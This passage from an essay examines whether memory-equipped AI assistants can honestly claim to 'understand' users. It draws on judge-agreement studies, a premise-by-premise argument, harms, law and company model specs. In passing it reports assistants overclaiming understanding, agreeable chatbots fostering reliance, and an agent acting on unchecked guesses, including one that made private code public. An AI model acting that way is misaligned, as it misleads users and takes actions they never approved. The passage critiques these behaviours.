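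Those people agreed with one another even less often, in 47 percent of cases. They were guessing how satisfied somebody else was, and a judge can't agree closely with people who disagree among themselves. *From Feelings to Metrics* (2026) found the same problem in a small trial where annotators compared answers from another user's point of view. Pairs of annotators agreed 40 percent of the time, no better than chance, and the annotators described the work as exhausting. The LLM judges agreed with each other every time, but that is weak evidence that they were right, since models can make the same mistake.

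Zhang and colleagues found a shared mistake of this kind. They asked three people and five models which facts about a user should affect the answer to a given request. Agreement, measured by Cohen's kappa (0 is chance and 1 is perfect), averaged 0.60 between models and 0.43 between people, but only 0.30 between models and people. The models rated 40 to 60 percent of the facts as relevant, compared with only about 20 percent for the people. The models also overrated the finished answers. The people found 54.6 percent of personalised answers no better than generic ones, and even the best model judge's ratings correlated with theirs at only about 0.37. Some judges gave higher ratings to answers that mentioned a fact about the user without really using it.

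None of these comparisons involved the users themselves. Balepur and colleagues interviewed 21 computer scientists for 90 minutes each while they used the research assistant that had profiled them. The users were satisfied with 73 percent of what it produced, and their complaints about the rest included nine common faults that the team's automatic measures had missed. The team then asked four LLM judges to predict whether a user had been satisfied. The judges received the same material the user had seen, a definition of the fault in question and six examples, but none did significantly better than always choosing the most common answer. In the team's automatic tests, judges preferred suggestions tailored to a synthetic user over generic ones more than 90 percent of the time, but the five people in a pilot study liked both about equally.

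This was a small study with models from 2025, and a newer judge might do better. But the figures no longer look contradictory when we compare the information the judge needed in each case. The judge does well when someone has written down what the user wants, less well when it has to match a bystander's impression, and badly when the answer depends on something only the user knows. *PERSONAJUDGE* (2026) proposes giving the judge a record of one person's earlier judgements and reasons so that it can imitate that person. This could help, but such a judge is itself a user model, and it would have to pass the same test as the assistant before anyone used it to grade assistants.

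Wang, Thomas and colleagues (2026) also simulate users' perspectives in *Memory makes the difference*, and find that irrelevant memories make answers less relevant to the topic. The finding is believable because a bystander can often see when an answer strays from the topic. But Ruth herself should grade the explanation that she stays late because of a bad review, since a bystander can't see whether it's true. She should grade it without knowing whose memories produced it.

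### What no score can settle

An assistant could pass all six steps without knowing Ruth personally. Suppose she exports her assistant's memories of her and gives the file to a different company's model. That model might predict her choices and explain her late nights as well as the assistant she has used for two years, even though it has never talked with her. If so, the scores depend on what is in the file and not on whether the model has interacted with her, so they can't establish interpersonal knowledge.

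Some people believe that understanding someone requires consciousness, perhaps because a mind that has never been tired or afraid couldn't know what those evenings are like for her. They can accept every result of the test and still deny that the assistant understands anyone, because the test can't show whether it is conscious. Searle's man in the room could produce every answer by following rules. If a conscious assistant and an unconscious one would both score 78 percent, or even 100 percent, the score gives no reason to think the assistant is one rather than the other.

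## What goes wrong when an assistant claims to understand, and what it can truthfully say

People tell each other "I understand" every day without having to prove it. If a friend says it after Ruth describes another late night, she can ask what he means, and she knows roughly how well he has judged her before. When an assistant says it, she has less evidence to judge the claim by, because she can't see which notes it used or how often its guesses about her have been right. An assistant overclaims if its words suggest more understanding than the evidence supports.

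### Where users meet the claim

Advertising is the most obvious source of overclaiming, but it may do the least damage. Most adults discount slogans, and a promise that an assistant will "learn what matters to you" is too vague to refute. Advertising may mainly affect how people interpret what the assistant tells them later.

A reply such as "I understand you" is more persuasive because it responds to something the user has just disclosed. It seems specific to that person, even if the model would have given the same reply to thousands of others.

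An assistant can overclaim on the page that lists its memories by presenting guesses and facts in the same form. ChatGPT saved "User likes Nirvana" after someone asked for similar bands, and the entry looks as certain as one giving the user's home town. Dash and colleagues quote a similar entry, which records that a named user "has a fear of failure". A reader can't tell whether the person said this outright, implied it over many months or had one bad evening. Users will notice a wrong home town at once, but a wrong trait is harder to reject because most people can remember some occasion that fits it.

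### The argument that "I understand you" misleads

Suppose Ruth writes at midnight that she keeps thinking about her manager's review, and the assistant replies, "I understand you, Ruth." The argument against this reply goes as follows:

1. The sentence asserts that the assistant grasps something about Ruth as a person, such as her reasons for staying late.
2. Users tend to believe it.
3. The evidence does not show that today's assistants have such a grasp.
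4. A sentence misleads people if it leads them to believe something without adequate evidence.
5. Therefore "I understand you" misleads users.

An obvious objection to premise 1 is that "I understand" is only a courtesy. When a call-centre worker says "I understand your frustration", the customer doesn't expect proof. This defence works for a plain "I understand" after an instruction, which means little more than "message received". We can test whether a remark is a courtesy or an assertion by imagining the speaker explaining afterwards that they were just being polite. The customer would not mind, but Ruth, who has just written about something she has told nobody else, probably would. That suggests she took the sentence as an assertion. A company will also find it harder to call the phrase a courtesy if it sells the assistant by promising that it knows her.

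Anthropic asks its own assistant, Claude, not to tell even the white lies that many people consider harmless, such as pretending to like a present. This rule is in the constitution it published for Claude in January 2026 and uses in training, and it means that good manners don't excuse Claude for saying "I understand you" if that is untrue.

Another reply is that the sentence is an assertion, but one that is true in a functional sense. On this view, to understand something is to be able to respond to it suitably, whatever happens inside. "I understand your question" is then often true, because current assistants can usually work out what people are asking. But "I understand you" is a claim about a person, and its functional equivalent is a grasp of Ruth's reasons, which is a demanding test. The AI agents in Behnam's study often made claims about users that the reference descriptions did not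 support. The functional reading therefore makes the claim testable without making it true. If an assistant passed such tests, premise 3 would be false for that assistant, and it could fairly say "I understand you" in this sense.

Users may believe an assistant that says it understands them even when they know it is a machine. Weizenbaum's secretary knew she was talking to a machine, and she still asked him to leave the room. The 20 ChatGPT users whom Chen and colleagues interviewed also knew the difference between a machine and a person. They thought that ChatGPT's memory, unlike a human's, didn't forget and was detailed, accurate and free of emotion. People with this view won't think that the assistant feels for them, but they may trust its description of them more, just as they trust a calculator over a friend's mental arithmetic. Their confidence is partly misplaced, because ChatGPT saves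 only a small part of what people tell it and rewrites much of what it saves.

Experiments on human-like language give premise 2 some support. In *Believing Anthropomorphism*, Cohn, Pushkarna and colleagues (2024) had 2,165 Americans use what appeared to be a language model. It answered either in text alone or in text with speech, and called itself either "I" or "the system". When it also spoke, people attributed more human characteristics to it and rated its information as more accurate. The word "I" also raised ratings of accuracy and lowered ratings of risk, but for only one of the topics. So a pronoun alone can sometimes affect how much people trust what they know is a machine. But the experiment did not test "I understand you", and it measured trust in information about the world, which may not carry over to what an assistant claims about its user.

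Premise 2 is therefore the least certain step. Some users will ignore the sentence or find it irritating. The argument is strongest for users who have just confided something, and for phrases that claim to understand the person, like "I understand you" or "I know you". It doesn't apply to "I see what you're asking".

### Four harms, and how well each is established

People who accept an assistant's claim to understand them may also accept its account of who they are. Blashki, the doctor who was bothered by how readily he had accepted ChatGPT's picture of his year, also received a written summary. It reduced 909 conversations to three themes: AI software for family doctors, the health of the planet, and creative pursuits with his family. He writes that he had done none of the work that usually produces self-knowledge. He worries that people readily adopt outside classifications of themselves,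 especially ones that seem authoritative, and may stop asking for themselves who they are.

Psychologists have observed the first part of this harm since Forer's experiment, in which students each accepted the same description as their own. The second part, a lasting change in how people see themselves, is still only a fear with AI memory, but a reasonable one, because chats are an unrepresentative sample of a life. Ruth asks her assistant about quick suppers, sleep and difficult emails, so a summary of her conversations will make her look tired and harassed. She has never needed help to enjoy a Sunday with her daughter, so those days will hardly appear. If she reads that "work stress" is the main theme of her year, she may give it more importance than it deserves.

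A second worry is that people will disclose more to an assistant that seems to understand them. Dash and colleagues found personal data in the ChatGPT memories of 91 percent of participants, and data that European law specially protects, such as health information, in those of 54 percent. But this doesn't show that participants disclosed it because they felt understood. *The Impact of a Chatbot's Ephemerality-Framing on Self-Disclosure Perceptions*, the experiment with a familiar chatbot and a stranger, found some evidence against the worry. When the first conversation was about emotions, people felt more comfortable opening up to the stranger. Some found the familiar chatbot intrusive.

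There is better evidence for a related harm. People disclose things without realising what the company will keep, as most of Chen's interviewees discovered. Dash and colleagues have built a tool that warns users when a message could lead to a sensitive memory and suggests another wording. More than 94 percent of its rewritten messages prevented the system from linking the sensitive information to the user, while keeping the purpose of the request.

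Emotional reliance is harder to assess. In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) followed 981 people who used ChatGPT for four weeks. Those who used it more each day were lonelier, more dependent on it and less sociable with other people. Since participants chose how much to use it, loneliness may have led to heavy use as well as the reverse. Ibrahim and colleagues provide stronger evidence of cause because they assigned people to chatbots at random in a three-week experiment. They found that an agreeable chatbot made dealing with other people feel more effortful and less satisfying. That chatbot remembered nothing, so the harm came from its agreement, not from memory.

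Lawsuits in the United States allege much worse. Carnegie Endowment (2026) describes a case in which a man murdered his mother and killed himself, and reports that Chinese policy discussions often cite a case against Character.ai, whose chatbots play characters. The chatbots may have done many things wrong at once, so even if a court upheld the allegations, it would be hard to tell how much an assistant's claim to understand its user had contributed.

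The last harm occurs when an agent acts on a guess that nobody has checked. Researchers have produced this harm in the laboratory, including the case of the agent that made private code public, but nobody knows how often it happens to ordinary users. Users may not notice when it does. If Ruth's agent declines an invitation because she "works long hours", the host may stop inviting her. Claiming to understand her makes this worse because it gives her a reason not to check the agent's guesses.

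### The cost of saying too little

It would be false for an assistant with a memory store to say that it is only a language model and knows nothing about anyone. A company could avoid all overclaiming this way, but the denial could harm users, because anyone who believed it would have no reason to look at what the company holds about them.

An assistant that is too modest can also withhold something useful. Blashki imagines one telling its user, "You're asking more about stress, sleep, and coping. Are you doing okay?" Pointing out such a change early might help someone who hasn't noticed it, and as a doctor he finds the possibility exciting. An assistant that only repeated what users had told it could not do this, because it would have to infer the pattern from many conversations. It would also be of little use to someone who asks whether to skip "the little pill" and has never named their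 illness.

Blashki's wording avoids both mistakes. The assistant reports that the user's questions have changed, which it could count, and then asks about something it can't see. "I can tell you're burning out" uses the same evidence but presents a diagnosis. The user might be writing a magazine article about stress, and the question makes it easy for them to say so.

Hedging reduces people's trust, which can be useful, though companies may not want it. In *"I'm Not Sure, But..."*, Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024) gave 404 people medical questions and, in some conditions, answers from a fictional AI search engine. When the answers began with phrases like "I'm not sure, but", people were less likely to agree with them and got more of the questions right, apparently because they relied less on wrong answers. Impersonal phrases like "It's not clear, but" had weaker effects that were not statistically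 significant. So the word "I" can help an assistant express doubt, and doesn't have to encourage misplaced trust.

### What the law covers

Most laws on human-like AI address a different mistake, the belief that the assistant is a person. Article 50 of the European Union's AI Act requires providers to inform people that they are dealing with an AI system, unless this would be obvious to a reasonably well-informed and observant person. California Legislature's *Companion chatbots* (2025), usually called SB 243, similarly requires operators to give notice if a reasonable person would otherwise be misled into thinking the chatbot was human. Ruth knows that her assistant is software, so neither duty protects her from the claim "I understand you".

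SB 243 gives more protection to children. If an operator knows that a user is a minor, it must disclose that the chatbot is an AI and, by default, repeat this at least every three hours during a continuing conversation, along with a reminder to take a break. Anyone injured by a violation can sue for their actual losses or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater. The law defines a companion chatbot partly by its ability to "sustain a relationship across multiple interactions", which memory makes much easier. It excludes bots used only for purposes such as customer service or productivity, but a general assistant that helps with spreadsheets and also talks with Ruth about her fears might not qualify. Nothing in the law concerns what a chatbot claims to know about its user.

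China's rules come closer to the problem. Five government departments issued interim measures in April 2026 on services that imitate a person's character, thinking and style of communication to provide continuing emotional interaction. They took effect on 15 July. According to the full Japanese translation, シティユーワ法律事務所's *人工知能擬人化インタラクティブサービス管理暫定弁法* (2026), providers may not:

- cater to users so excessively that this induces emotional dependence or addiction and damages their real relationships;
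- use psychological manipulation to lead users into unreasonable decisions that harm their interests;
- make it a goal of the service to replace social contact, control users' psychology or induce dependence.

Providers must also tell users that they are dealing with an AI, remind them more prominently if they show signs of excessive dependence, and warn every user about the time spent after every two hours of continuous use. The fines are small, at most 200,000 yuan, which Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026) converts to about $30,000, but authorities can also order a provider to stop the service.

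These rules could apply to a chatbot that kept telling lonely people it understood them better than their families did. A false claim to understand someone would not break the rules by itself, because they concern dependence and manipulation, not accuracy. They also exclude work assistants that don't involve continuing emotional interaction. Users can copy and delete their chat records and other interaction data, but the rules don't mention what a provider has inferred from those records. Ruth could delete the conversation about the review, but a note that she is afraid of her manager might remain.

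*价值嵌入与程序防御* (辛, 2026) compares an earlier draft of the Chinese measures with laws in New York and California. On this account, American law treats AI as a neutral tool and lets users decide what relationship to have with it, intervening mainly to prevent extremes such as suicide. Chinese law treats users as vulnerable and is meant to shape the relationship itself. The American approach depends on users making informed choices, which overclaiming makes harder. Someone could therefore favour leaving adults free to confide in chatbots and still want companies to stop exaggerating what the chatbots understand.

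American law bans deceptive business practices in general, and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces the ban. In 2025 the FTC finalised an order against DoNotPay, a company that had advertised "the world's first robot lawyer". According to the FTC, the company had never tested whether its chatbot performed as well as a human lawyer. A claim that an assistant "understands you" could raise the same problem if ordinary customers took it as a statement of fact. A company would probably answer that the claim is only a vague boast, which advertising law tolerates. The vagueness that makes the claim impossible to test would then also protect the company. A more specific promise, such as "predicts what you'll choose", would be easier to challenge.

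The FTC also began an inquiry into companion chatbots in September 2025, when it ordered seven companies, including OpenAI, Meta and Alphabet, to explain how they assess the chatbots' effects on children and teenagers. The inquiry is not a finding that anyone broke the law.

### What the companies ask of their own models

OpenAI's Model Spec, which describes how the company wants its models to behave, deals with memory more directly than any of these laws. The version revised on 29 October 2026 has a section on using context, including memories. According to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、AIの行動指針「Model Spec」改定* (2026), a model should carry forward preferences and corrections so that users needn't repeat them, but it must distinguish what a user said from what it has inferred. It must also make no unsupported claims about what the system has stored, deleted or forgotten. A model that follows these rules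 could not present "User likes Nirvana" as something the user had told it, and it could tell Ruth that it had forgotten the review only if it had evidence that the note was gone.

In one of OpenAI's examples, a user who once asked for help to avoid ordering sweets on impulse now wants a lava cake. Placing the order without comment ignores the earlier request, while refusing gives it too much weight. The model should ask whether this is a deliberate exception or whether the user would like to wait before deciding. *OpenAI veut que ChatGPT comprenne vos intentions* (Loupia, 2026) describes another example, in which a user asks for a message to colleagues suggesting a different restaurant. The pregnancy that the user confided in another conversation may well be the reason for the change, so the model should let it influence the plan without mentioning it in the message.

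The Spec also limits what a model may do with a good prediction. *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a passage about a user who might later regret sending an angry email. The model can raise this and help the user reflect, but it should not treat its prediction as "a decision the user has already made". Ruth would still get to decide whether to accept an invitation even if her agent could predict with 95 percent confidence that she would turn it down.

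Mowshowitz complains that many of the new examples have answers too obvious to teach a model what to do in hard cases. The cake example seems to be one of them, because the user had made an explicit request. The case would be harder if the assistant had only inferred from late-night orders that the user eats sweets when unhappy. Asking "Is this a deliberate exception?" would then reveal a guess the user never invited and might find humiliating. Keeping quiet might be kinder, and it would be more consistent with the distinction between what someone said and what the model inferred.

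According to Mowshowitz's summary, the Spec tells the model to work remembered information in silently or naturally where possible. This makes conversation more pleasant, but users can't correct guesses that the assistant never mentions. Chen's interviewees wanted memory to be more visible and easier to control. A sensible compromise is for the assistant to use a memory silently when a mistake would be obvious and do little harm, as with a vegetarian recipe, and to mention it when it affects an action or a judgement about the person.

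OpenAI asks its models to be truthful about what they know, what they do and where they are uncertain, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026). In its constitution, Anthropic asks Claude to express no more confidence than it has and to avoid creating false impressions through technically true statements. The second of Anthropic's requirements is relevant to a statement like "I've been thinking about what you told me." This might be technically defensible if a background process had just rewritten the assistant's memories of the user, but most people would picture something quite different.

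These statements describe what the companies are aiming for. OpenAI acknowledges that its models don't yet fully reflect the Spec, and both documents are mainly about how models behave, so they place little restraint on marketing. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* says that models need to "understand human intentions and values". That is a reasonable research goal, but a claim that customers already have such a model would need evidence.

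### Wording for each of the five claims

An assistant can tell its user a good deal without overclaiming. The table gives examples for Ruth, assuming that the records mentioned exist.

| Claim | Hard to defend | Easier to defend |
|---|---|---|
| Recall | "I remember everything about you." | "You told me in March that an audit was keeping you at work until ten." |
| Individual prediction | "I know what you'd want." | "You refused the last four Sunday calls, so I expect you'd refuse this one. Shall I decline?" |
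| Apt use | "I know what matters to you." | "I chose quick recipes because you said your evenings were short. Is that still true?" |
| Grasp of reasons | "I understand why you can't switch off." | "You said the audit keeps you late. I wondered whether the review does too, but that's a guess." |
| Interpersonal knowledge | "I know you." | "We've exchanged messages since last May, and I have notes from some of them." |

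An assistant can honestly say the sentence about March only if the system has kept the date and the original remark, and consolidation often removes both. If its store contains only "User has a demanding job with long hours", it can't honestly tell Ruth when she said so, or even that she did. Relying on the model to report which source it used isn't safe either, because it may give a plausible but wrong one. The software around the model should attach the source from the record, so that Ruth can open the message and read it.

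Predictions need a different kind of support. Four refused calls are a reason to expect a fifth refusal, and Ruth can judge how strong that reason is. An assistant that has kept count could add that eight of its last ten similar predictions were right. It should not say it is, for example, "80 percent sure" unless someone has checked that its stated confidence matches its accuracy.

When discussing Ruth's reasons, the assistant should keep her explanation separate from its own and let her reject the assistant's. Even a tentative guess can be intrusive, so any guess should bear on what she is asking. The question about the review is worth asking if she wants help with her sleep, but not if she wants a birthday poem for her sister.

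"We've exchanged messages since last May" describes the history and leaves open whether the assistant knows the user. If Ruth asks directly whether the assistant knows her, it could answer that it has notes on what she has told it, that it can sometimes guess what she will choose, and that people disagree about whether a system like this can know anyone. Most users won't want that answer often, and adding it to every recipe would soon become tiresome. The assistant need only give it when asked, and not imply anything that contradicts it the rest of the time.

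The memory page could likewise show, for each entry, whether the user said it or the system inferred it, when, and from which messages. The summary that Willison extracted from ChatGPT in 2025 already did part of this by listing the conversations behind its claim about pelicans.
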